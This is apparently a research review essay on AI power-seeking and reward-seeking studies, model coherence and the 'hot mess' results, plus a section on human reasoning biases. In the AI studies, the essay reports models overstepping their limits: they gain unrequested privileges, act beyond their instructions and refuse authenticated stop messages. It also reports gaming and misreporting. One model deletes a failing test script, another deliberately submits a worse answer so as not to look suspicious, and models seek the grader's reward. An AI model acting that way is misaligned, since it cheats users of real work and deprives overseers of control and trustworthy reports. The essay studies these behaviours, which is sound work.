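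Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs in only 11 of the 1,680 records that the model suspected it was being tested, and in ten of those it didn't take the shortcut. But a model can behave differently under test without writing down its suspicions, and searching the records wouldn't reveal that.

### Longer jobs with wider access

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave agents more control over a computer and more time to use it. Seven models acted as system administrators, each working through ten tasks in a single conversation. *SysAdmin* defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. For example, an agent told to create a read-only account for an auditor would count as seeking power if it did so but also gave itself new privileges.

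Another copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models tested, served as the judge. It flagged power-seeking in 51 of the 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed in 40 cases, or 1.4% of all tasks. After correction for false alarms, the rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to about 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other five models between 0.3% and 1.5%. The true rates could be higher, because the reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had not flagged. In a separate check, the judge flagged all 40 runs in which prompts explicitly told a model to gain privileges and resist termination, so it can at least detect blatant cases.

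Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure may be too high. The model could see the names of later tasks, and after finishing one task it sometimes started the next without waiting for instructions, guessing from the name what to do. This went beyond its instructions, but it looks more like confusion than an attempt to gain power.

Threats did not increase power-seeking. When the prompt warned that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, the judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks, compared with 14 of 700 without the warning. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat by going back to repair earlier tasks, and it wrote openly that it was trying to get above 70%. Azarm and colleagues count this as self-preservation, but most managers would welcome the same response from an employee, though they might want to know about the changes first.

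Another result is harder to classify. Partway through the work, a message with the correct security code told the model to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these messages, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Opus's reasoning was that an attacker could have copied the code from its original instructions. Azarm and colleagues treat this as resistance to a goal change and exclude it from the power-seeking rates. These refusals would be a serious problem for anyone who needed to stop an agent quickly, but a model that obeyed every message containing the code would be easier to hijack.

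The models sought power more often on long tasks. The rate was 8.7% when a task took 16 to 20 turns (a turn is one step by the agent) and 1.0% when it took five or fewer. Part of the increase arises because longer tasks give models more chances to seek power. If the short tasks averaged four turns and every turn carried the same risk, an 18-turn task would have a rate of about 4.4%. The rest could be because models seek power more when tasks are difficult, or because seeking power itself uses up turns. Among individual models, the pattern was clear only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2.

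Grok 4 Fast had the lowest rate of misconduct because it gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns. It completed at most 43% of its tasks in any condition. GPT-5.2 completed up to 75% but cheated more. After failing for 15 turns to set up one piece of software, it deleted the script meant to test the result. A low rate of misconduct can therefore mean that a model behaves well or that it gives up early.

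Mia Hopman and colleagues also found low rates in *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (2026), which tested whether models would covertly preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals in realistic situations. The results were very sensitive to short additions to the prompt that encouraged the model to act on its own initiative. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe the study as the closest to their own, but the three studies count different kinds of behaviour, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

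### Whether the rate rises with capability

Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to be better at noticing when power would be useful. If that effect dominates, more capable models should have higher rates. The fairest quick comparison is between models from the same developer, which are likely to have more of their training in common:

| Test | Developer | Less capable model | More capable model |
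|---|---|---|---|
| Office jobs | Google | Gemini 3 Flash: 17.3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 16.7% |
| Office jobs | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6: at most 6.5% | Claude Opus 4.6: 0% |
| Office jobs | OpenAI | GPT-5.4: at most 6.5% | GPT-5.5: 0% |
| System administration | Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 5.6% |
| System administration | OpenAI | GPT-5 mini: 0.3% | GPT-5.2: 1.5% |
| System administration | xAI | Grok 4 Fast: 0% | Grok 4: 0.8% |

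In the office jobs, no developer's stronger model had a higher rate than its weaker one, but in system administration, all three developers' stronger models did. Neither pattern is strong. The two Gemini models in the office jobs differ by a single run, and the gap between GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 is about five tasks in 400. A rate of 0% in 168 runs is compatible with a true rate of around 2%. Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones.

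Greater capability could easily discourage shortcuts in some ways and encourage them in others. A stronger model can finish more jobs by the official route, so it needs shortcuts less. But it may also work on a hard job for longer and recognise more ways to cheat. Its disposition matters too. GPT-5.5 stopped at the blocked budget job because it wouldn't take the credits, although it had a tool for taking them.

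Rates differed much more clearly by developer than by capability. In the office jobs, the two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, and their combined rate was 14.8 percentage points above that of the other eight. Lack of ability probably doesn't explain this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of Google's leading models. Differences in training are a more plausible explanation, but the test can't show which ones were responsible.

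Training in good behaviour also complicates the comparison. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning for traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction improved a model's scores on several alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one small open model but found much weaker effects on others. If a developer makes a model more capable and improves this training at the same time, the measured rate shows only their combined effect.

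Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are strong models with clean records, at least in the office jobs. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recorded a higher rate of cheating for another strong model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, than for any other public model tested in the same set-up. Cheating on a test isn't the same as seeking power, but both involve using forbidden means to reach a goal.

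A model that is safe mainly because it couldn't carry out a catastrophic plan may become dangerous as it grows more capable, even if its propensities never change. The tests don't show how likely this is, because taking another team's credits is very different from the catastrophic goal pursuit that Thorstad describes. The tests are also short, and Azarm and colleagues suggest that future ones run for days or weeks, which would give an agent time to build up control over its surroundings.

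### What training selects for

Finished models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show what any one part of their training did. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called InstrumentalEval to examine whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues classify the test as narrow and as a mixture of capability and propensity. Models trained in different ways also often differ in ability, which makes it hard to tell whether a difference in their results reflects a difference in propensity.

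Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead compared early and late versions of a single model, taken from a capabilities-focused training run of o3 that included no safety training. They looked for reward-seeking, meaning that a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. Ngo and colleagues had predicted that training might produce a goal of this kind.

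Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to please the grader usually acts just like one that wants to do what its developers intended. The two come apart only when the grader and the developers want different things. Højmark and colleagues created such conflicts by changing the model's beliefs. They generated thousands of documents, including news articles and internal memos, in which the grader preferred one kind of behaviour and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If *R* is how often a copy shows the behaviour, the measure is

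$$R(\text{grader for, leadership against})-R(\text{grader against, leadership for})$$

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one means that it sides with the leadership.

In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to its supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. The early version broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 24% if they said that it rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents about rewarding honesty changed its behavior much more than those about rewarding task completion.

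The trend also appeared across 14 coding tests, which covered choices as trivial as single or double quotation marks. When the documents set users against the leadership, with no grader involved, the gap changed much less during training. This suggests that the model had become more sensitive to the grader specifically, rather than to whatever it read. The method also gave the right answer for three models that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership.

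The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. The o3 versions had received no safety training, so their rates can't be applied directly to the models people use. Still, Anthropic has found some signs of reward-seeking in its own models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader that the model hadn't mentioned. Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

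Højmark and colleagues expect more training to strengthen reward-seeking because working out what the grader rewards helps with almost every training task, much as money helps with almost every goal. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during training. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking prevail even if it starts very rare.

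Training on more kinds of task favors strategies that work on all of them, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks, split evenly among ten kinds, and each task on which a strategy works makes that strategy 1% more common. A trick that works on only one kind becomes 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as common, while a strategy that works on every kind, such as pleasing the grader, becomes 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as common. Even if pleasing the grader started out one-thousandth as common as the trick, it would end up about eight times as common. With only two kinds of task, it would end up about one-seventh as common.

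Training can only strengthen a general strategy that already exists. Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a system whose past thoughts about reward were never reinforced won't choose its actions to get reward. This objection is weaker for a model that already reasons about its grader. In tests designed to reveal such reasoning, the early and late versions of o3 both wrote it down in about 30% of cases.

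A reward-seeking model does not necessarily seek power. It behaves well when a good grader is assessing it, because good behaviour earns reward. Højmark and colleagues worry about what happens when the grader is absent or mistaken, and they suggest that in an extreme case the model might try to take control of the reward process. That would be an example of instrumental convergence, with the model seeking power as a means to its final goal of reward.

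Training could also teach a model to value resources directly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. For example, a company might reward a sales agent for the size of its advertising budget as well as for its sales. The agent could then learn to collect budget it has no use for, like the agent that kept collecting keys after it ran out of boxes.

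According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as playing down problems in their work. The paper describes this behaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly consistent with a family of related motives to do well in training and tests.

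## Whether greater capability makes behaviour more coherent

The instrumental convergence argument assumes an agent that wants roughly the same things for a long time. Gaining power usually takes many steps, and the early ones are useful only if the agent keeps the goal that prompted them. A chess robot that stole a computer but lost interest in chess a day later wouldn't go on to gather resources for years. If agents become more consistent as they become more capable, the argument applies to them better, but if they become less consistent, their failures may look more like accidents.

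People call an agent "coherent" if its preferences don't contradict one another, if it sticks to one set of goals, or if it does the same thing whenever it gets the same task. An agent can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, someone can order the same lunch every day and still change careers every year.

### The argument from sure losses

Omohundro's driver, who keeps paying to go round the same three cities, is caught in what philosophers call a money pump, a series of trades that ends in a sure loss. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory exactly when they meet four conditions:

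- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two options, even if only to judge them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which one it prefers.
- **Continuity:** a high enough chance of the best of three options beats the middle one, and a high enough risk of the worst doesn't.

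The argument for coherence is that an agent that violates these conditions is open to sure losses, and that advanced AI systems will avoid such losses and so behave as if they maximise expected utility. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* adds that people couldn't spot the inconsistencies left in a machine far cleverer than they are, so it may make sense to treat it as coherent.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses. Linking the theorem's conditions to losses takes a further argument, which he thinks fails for completeness. Suppose an agent can't rank a Fabergé egg against its wedding album, even if someone adds a dollar to the egg. It can take the egg and the dollar now, or wait and then choose between the album and the egg alone. Its preferences allow it to wait and then pick the egg,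 which loses it a dollar for nothing. It can avoid this by never taking anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so if it has passed up the egg and the dollar, it takes the album. This rule never makes it act against its preferences, and it protects it from every money pump that targets incomplete preferences.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* defends the first three conditions with money pumps, but Thornley points out that the pumps for the other conditions assume completeness, so much of the argument depends on completeness.

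Much like Bostrom, Bales (2025) doubts in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* that full protection against money pumps would be worth the effort. To run one, an adversary must know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to trade. Real exploitation more often involves fraud, force or better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against those. Company boards that vote by majority can end up preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, yet competition hasn't eliminated them. Bales still thinks that pressure to be competent will push AI systems some way towards maximising expected utility.

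He also explains why this would tell us little by itself. Suppose someone swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. They may be wasting their money, or they may want different foods at different times, in which case they are maximising their utility. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so we need to know something about what an agent wants before we can predict that it will seek power.

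### Whether language models' preferences fit together

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models violated transitivity less often, with the rate falling below 1% for the largest, and a single utility function predicted their choices better than it predicted those of smaller models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that one ranking per subject predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing in seven newer models, but reported a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour.

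Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a harder test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and had models compare every version with 30 other statements. A model that prefers one version to a given statement should also prefer any better version to it. A model passed on a given statement only if it never chose the outcome less often as the outcome improved.

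| Version of GPT-5.4 | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest of the three models was not the most consistent. Reasoning before answering helped all three, but it lowered the pass rate of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

A model fails the test for one small dip, even if the general trend is right, but a model that gave the same answer to every version would always pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but its choices changed little as the outcomes improved, so the rate may overstate its coherence.

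### The hot mess conjecture

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) conjectured that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. He observed that humans seem to be the cleverest animals, yet they change their goals and constantly sabotage themselves.

He tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four people listed 60 entities between them: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence. Nobody did both rankings, and he didn't tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

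The rankers largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because the instructions described it in several ways. Rankers were to judge both how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. In the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a commenter points out that a thermostat is far more coherent than Google by the first description, only because Google does more things. An agent with many complicated goals could still pursue them efficiently.

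Sohl-Dickstein himself raised a similar doubt, that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone and look less so only because people understand fewer of its actions. The survey, which he called a pilot, is better evidence about people's impressions of coherence than about the entities themselves.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to replace impressions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same tasks at least 30 times each and split their errors into two parts. If a model passes a software test with probability *p*, the split is

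$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{total error}}=\underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{consistent part}}+\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{inconsistent part}}$$

With several tests, each part is the average over the tests. Error-incoherence is the inconsistent part divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time, and it approaches 1 when almost all of the error comes from differences between attempts. Here are three models that each take ten tests:

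| Results | Total error | Consistent part | Inconsistent part | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes five tests, always fails the other five | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes each test half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Passes each test 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The third model is the best and has the highest error-incoherence. On a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that improves at the test becomes more incoherent by this measure.

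The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. Developers have since released much stronger models. The models in the experiments answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. For the multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a different formula that divides error in a similar way.

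### Longer reasoning and larger models

Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer and, in the software tasks, as they took more actions. Sonnet 4's answers to one question about being disconnected switched back and forth on almost every attempt, but Hägele and colleagues chose this example because it was among the most extreme.

The paper's finding is informative, although a commenter called it trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. Mistakes can become more frequent without becoming less consistent. A model that can't do a task at all may fail in the same way every time. If a model had the same chance of passing every test, making the tests harder would lower its error-incoherence.

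Hägele and colleagues also split attempts at the same question into those with reasoning longer and shorter than the median. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although its accuracy was similar. Question difficulty can't explain this difference, but the result doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, because an attempt that has gone wrong may also take longer to finish.

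Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the results were very noisy. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

The clearest increase in incoherence with size came from a toy experiment. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced the consistent part of their error much faster than the inconsistent part, so they seemed to learn where to go before they learned to get there reliably.

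Averaging several answers, known as ensembling, makes a model more consistent. Averaging divides the inconsistent part of the error by the number of answers and leaves the consistent part unchanged. If the two parts are 0.08 and 0.02, error-incoherence is 80%. Averaging four answers lowers it to 50%, and averaging 16 lowers it to 20%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the pattern with o4-mini on science questions. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, a setting that lets them think for longer, also reduced error-incoherence slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between naturally long and short attempts.

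### Repeated attempts by newer agents

Later studies have repeated tasks with newer models. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, with five attempts per task. They measured consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five attempts have the same result, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do.

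Consistency remained low even for the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This may be partly because a model that always fails gets a perfect consistency score, which drops once the model starts to succeed occasionally. In customer service, the most capable model from each developer also followed the rules most often, so inconsistent results did not come with more rule-breaking.

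*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that results varied between attempts on 18% to 46% of 50 tasks, depending on the model. A version of Claude Sonnet had the highest rate. In a separate run on the larger set from which the 50 tasks came, its results varied on only 25% of tasks, so these rates are unstable. It passed 24 tasks in the larger set at least once, but only 12 of them every time.

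Some failures on complex tasks are very consistent. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analysis, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash each failed all three attempts at all 18 tasks in one category. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that models tended to take the same wrong path on long tasks they always failed, and that their paths varied most on tasks they sometimes completed. Better guidance during the task might help with the inconsistent failures, but fixing the consistent ones requires a more capable model.

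### From inconsistent errors to risk

Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the share of error that is inconsistent does not measure how large the error is. An older model might have a total error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is inconsistent, and a newer one a total error of 0.05, of which 0.04 is inconsistent. Error-incoherence would then have risen from 25% to 80%, even though the newer model has less of both consistent and inconsistent error.

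One of the paper's authors replied that this would still be good news, because any unintended goal would be less likely to persist across copies of the model or over time. That would follow if consistent errors reflected goals, but most of the consistent errors in the experiments probably didn't. A model that always gets the same physics question wrong may just not know the physics. A model hiding a bad goal would try to answer well during tests. The author expects such a model to fail consistently, but a test would reveal this only if it included a situation where the model acted on the goal.

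Hägele and colleagues conceded that their original term, "incoherence", had confused readers and that their blog post had overstated the implications. They revised the post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They still defend the paper, partly because intelligence and incoherence rose together in two of three settings. But those two were the survey and the toy networks, and the results for real language models were mixed.

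They also make an exception for goals that developers instil by mistake. If the training rewards are wrong, a more capable model learns the wrong target more exactly, and consistent error could become the main kind of error. Roughly this happened with the versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues compared, where further training made the model's behaviour depend much more on what the grader rewarded.

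Inconsistency makes some dangers smaller and others larger. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, completes a plan of 100 steps only 37% of the time. A takeover would presumably need many steps, so unreliability is some protection against it. But if an agent does something disastrous in 1% of its tasks, there is a 63% chance of at least one disaster in 100 tasks.

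A less coherent agent can still be the more dangerous one if it is capable enough. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with an ability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently would have an effective ability of 9, while one with an ability of 1,000 that applies 30% coherently would have 300. In the online discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a critic rejects the idea that weak agents are safe from less coherent ones. For example, humans may be less coherent than worms, but other animals have much more to fear from humans.

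A capable agent might also make itself more consistent. Hägele and colleagues note that ensembling is often impractical in the real world, because an agent can't take an irreversible action several times and average the results. But it can draft a plan several times and compare the drafts before it acts.

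## Which reasoning errors decline with intelligence in people

Trying again doesn't fix the errors that Hägele and colleagues call consistent, and human cognitive biases are errors of this kind. People who score higher on intelligence tests are less prone to some biases. Psychologists have found almost no difference for others, including several of the most famous, though this result depends a good deal on how they run the experiment.

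### Three ways to get a problem wrong

In *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, Stanovich attributes failures of rational thinking either to settling for an answer that takes little effort or to lacking the right "mindware", the rules and strategies a person has to learn. He and West developed this into an account of when intelligence should help. To avoid a bias, a person must know the relevant rule, notice that it applies, and hold back the intuitive answer long enough to work out a better one.

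Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave 331 people problems like this one. One percent of a population has skin cancer. A test detects 99.5% of cases and comes back positive for 0.5% of healthy people. How likely is it that someone who tests positive has skin cancer?

The tempting answer is 99.5%. But out of 20,000 people, 200 have skin cancer, and 199 of them test positive. Of the 19,800 healthy people, 99 test positive too. The probability is therefore

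$$\frac{199}{199+99}\approx 67\%$$

The 1% is the base rate, and ignoring it is called base-rate neglect. Each of the three requirements can fail here:

- **She doesn't know the rule.** She suspects that 99.5% is too high for such a rare disease, but has never learned how to combine the two figures. She takes their average and answers 50%.
- **She doesn't notice that she needs it.** She has passed a statistics course and could solve the problem, but 99.5% comes to mind at once and looks fine, so she writes it down.
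- **She can't keep it up.** She works out that 199 of the 200 people with cancer test positive, loses her thread before she gets to the healthy people, and divides 199 by 200. This brings her back to 99.5%.

The last two failures produce the same answer, so a researcher who sees only the answer can't tell them apart. Intelligence should help most with the last, because calculating while ignoring a tempting answer takes concentration and working memory. It should help somewhat with the first, since more intelligent people tend to learn more rules, but nobody can use a rule they haven't learned. It should help least with the second. Intelligence tests give little practice at noticing, because test-takers are told to think hard and, as Burgoyne and colleagues point out, the puzzles don't usually suggest a wrong answer.

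The account assumes that the first answer to come to mind is wrong, which may be less true of more intelligent people. Thompson (2018) had 224 people judge base-rate problems either by the statistics or by a stereotype in the description, half of them under a strict deadline. When the two pointed to different answers, more able people did better when judging by the statistics, while less able people did better when judging by the stereotype. The deadline did not change this pattern. The statistics seem to have come to mind for the more able group even when they were judging by the stereotype, and to have interfered with that judgment. Burgoyne and colleagues suggest that practice has made statistical reasoning of this kind automatic for them. If so, part of the benefit of intelligence is that the first answer is more often right and does not need to be overridden.

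### Which biases decline

In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) reported seven studies in which many classic biases were unrelated to cognitive ability. In a further experiment, four other biases declined as cognitive ability rose. The table lists some biases from each group.

| Bias | Example | Lower in more able people? |
|---|---|---|
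| Anchoring | An arbitrary number pulls someone's estimate toward it | No |
| Framing | A treatment sounds better with "90% survive" than with "10% die" | No |
| Conjunction fallacy | Linda seems likelier to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller | No |
| Sunk cost | Someone sits through a bad film because they paid for the ticket | No |
| Outcome bias | A sensible operation looks like a mistake because the patient died | No |
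| Denominator neglect | Eight winning tickets in 100 look better than one in 10 | Yes |
| Probability matching | Someone varies their guesses when always guessing the likelier colour would win more | Yes |
| Belief bias | A valid argument seems invalid because its conclusion is false | Yes |
| Matching bias | In the four-card task, people pick the cards that the rule mentions | Yes |

Base-rate neglect, omission bias (judging harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting) and myside bias are also unrelated to intelligence.

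Probability matching is an example of an error that people can detect with a little calculation. Suppose a bag holds 70 red balls and 30 blue, and someone guesses the colour of each ball before drawing it and putting it back. Guessing red every time is right 70% of the time. Probability matching means guessing red on 70% of draws and blue on the rest. This feels more balanced, but it is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

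In the four-card task, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, D, 4 and 7, and people are asked which two cards would test the rule that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is the A and the 7, because an odd number behind the A or an A behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, but the rule allows any letter behind an even number, so that card can't break it. On average, the people in Burgoyne and colleagues' study solved fewer than one of ten such problems, and their success rate on the abstract ones was about 6%.

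Even where intelligence helps people reason better, it helps only a little. In their 2014 article, Stanovich and West put the correlation between intelligence and performance on probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks at roughly 0.20 to 0.35, which means intelligence accounts for about 4% to 12% of the variance in performance.

The pattern fits their account fairly well. People judging whether an argument is valid know they should use logic, and the difficulty is ignoring what they believe about the conclusion, whereas people guessing a quantity after hearing an arbitrary number get no hint that they need to resist its influence. But Stanovich and West proposed the account alongside these results, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

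More intelligent people also seem somewhat less likely to be taken in by impressive-sounding nonsense. Sepúlveda-Páez, Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues screened 451 articles for a set of meta-analyses published in 2025, *Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems*. They found that people with lower cognitive ability, and those who put more faith in intuition, were more likely to find meaning in grand but empty sentences. This error differs from anchoring and framing because readers have a good chance of catching it if they stop to ask what the sentence means.

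### Seeing one version or both

Most of the biases that Stanovich and West found to be unrelated to ability came from between-group tests, in which each person sees only one version of the problem. This design matters a great deal for biases like framing. In a well-known problem from Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One group chooses between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. The other chooses between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody dies. Both groups have the same options, but people tend to prefer certainty when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

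Suppose that 70% of both more and less able people choose the certain option in the first version, and 30% in the second. If each person sees only one version, the gap is 40 percentage points in both groups. Now suppose that everyone answers both versions, and that anyone who notices they are equivalent gives the same answer twice. If half of the more able people notice this, and a tenth of the less able, the gap shrinks to 20 points in the more able group and 36 in the less able group. Both groups are as sensitive to the wording as before, but seeing both versions lets people notice the equivalence, and the more able do so more often.

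Studies of the conjunction fallacy show a similar contrast. The fallacy was unrelated to ability in Stanovich and West's between-group tests. Burgoyne and colleagues showed each person both statements about Linda, along with six similar problems, and the number of correct answers correlated at 0.39 with scores on a test of finding patterns in shapes. Their sample was also more varied than a typical group of students, so the design may not explain the whole difference.

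Which kind of test is more relevant depends on the situation. In everyday life people usually see only one version of a description. A shopper sees a yoghurt labelled 95% fat-free, without the same yoghurt labelled 5% fat beside it, so the between-group result is probably the better guide to whether the label will sway her. A test that shows each person both versions is more relevant to a committee that has both descriptions in its papers.

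Between-group tests are also less precise. They can't score any one person for framing, because a single answer can't show whether that person is consistent. Researchers must instead check whether the gap between versions is smaller among more able people. With 400 people, split evenly by ability and by version, and the percentages used above, the margin of error on the difference between the two ability groups' gaps is about 18 percentage points. A study of this size could easily miss a drop in the gap from 40 points among less able people to 30 among more able people. Seven studies that mostly point the same way make a large overall benefit unlikely, but modest benefits are still possible.

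Corbin, McElroy and Black (2010), in *Memory reflected in our decisions*, tested 86 people and found clear framing effects among those with high working memory capacity but not among those with low capacity. They suggest that people with more capacity took in and elaborated on more of the wording. Ability could plausibly make a bias worse in this way, but 86 people are far too few to establish it.

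### Student samples and unreliable tests

Many of the weak correlations come from university students, who differ less in ability than the general population. A commenter on *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations* notes that most of Stanovich and West's data came from students in the upper half of SAT takers (the SAT is the American university admissions test), and suspects that the correlations would be much higher in a full cross-section of people.

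A standard correction gives a rough estimate of how much higher the correlations would be in the general population. If the students' IQs have a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 15, a correlation of 0.20 among them corresponds to about 0.29 in the general population, and one of 0.35 to about 0.49. But a correlation of 0.05 would rise only to about 0.07, so a bias that is almost unrelated to ability among students would still be only weakly related to it in the general population. The correction assumes that ability matters equally at every level. If ability helped only people who were below average, a study of students would miss the benefit.

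Unreliable tests weaken correlations too. A test is reliable if its questions, or repeated sittings, rank people in much the same order. Many bias tests have only a few questions, and a lucky guess on one of them moves a person a long way up the ranking. The usual correction for this is

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1\times\text{reliability}_2}}$$

Applied to three of Burgoyne and colleagues' tests and their shape-pattern test, which has a reliability of 0.81, it gives:

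| Bias test | Reliability | Observed correlation with pattern test | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Base rates against a stereotype | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Four-card task | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The corrected figures assume a perfect test, which doesn't exist, but they better estimate how closely the underlying abilities are related. Two of the three are well above the range that Stanovich and West give. The four-card figure may be low because almost everyone failed, so people's results varied too little for ability to explain much.

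### When more able people do worse

On problems like the one about skin cancer, people who did better on the pattern test tended to be further from the correct answer (a correlation of 0.32), the reverse of what Burgoyne and colleagues expected. People were off by 41 percentage points on average.

The wording of the problems may partly explain this. Burgoyne and colleagues point out that some problems never gave the false-alarm rate, and that the skin cancer problem gave it in a confusing way. Scoring people by their distance from the right answer can also favor people who guess. Someone who guesses 50% misses by 17 points, while someone who reads the problem carefully and answers with the test's accuracy misses by 33. But other ways of scoring produced similar correlations, so the scoring method is at most part of the explanation.

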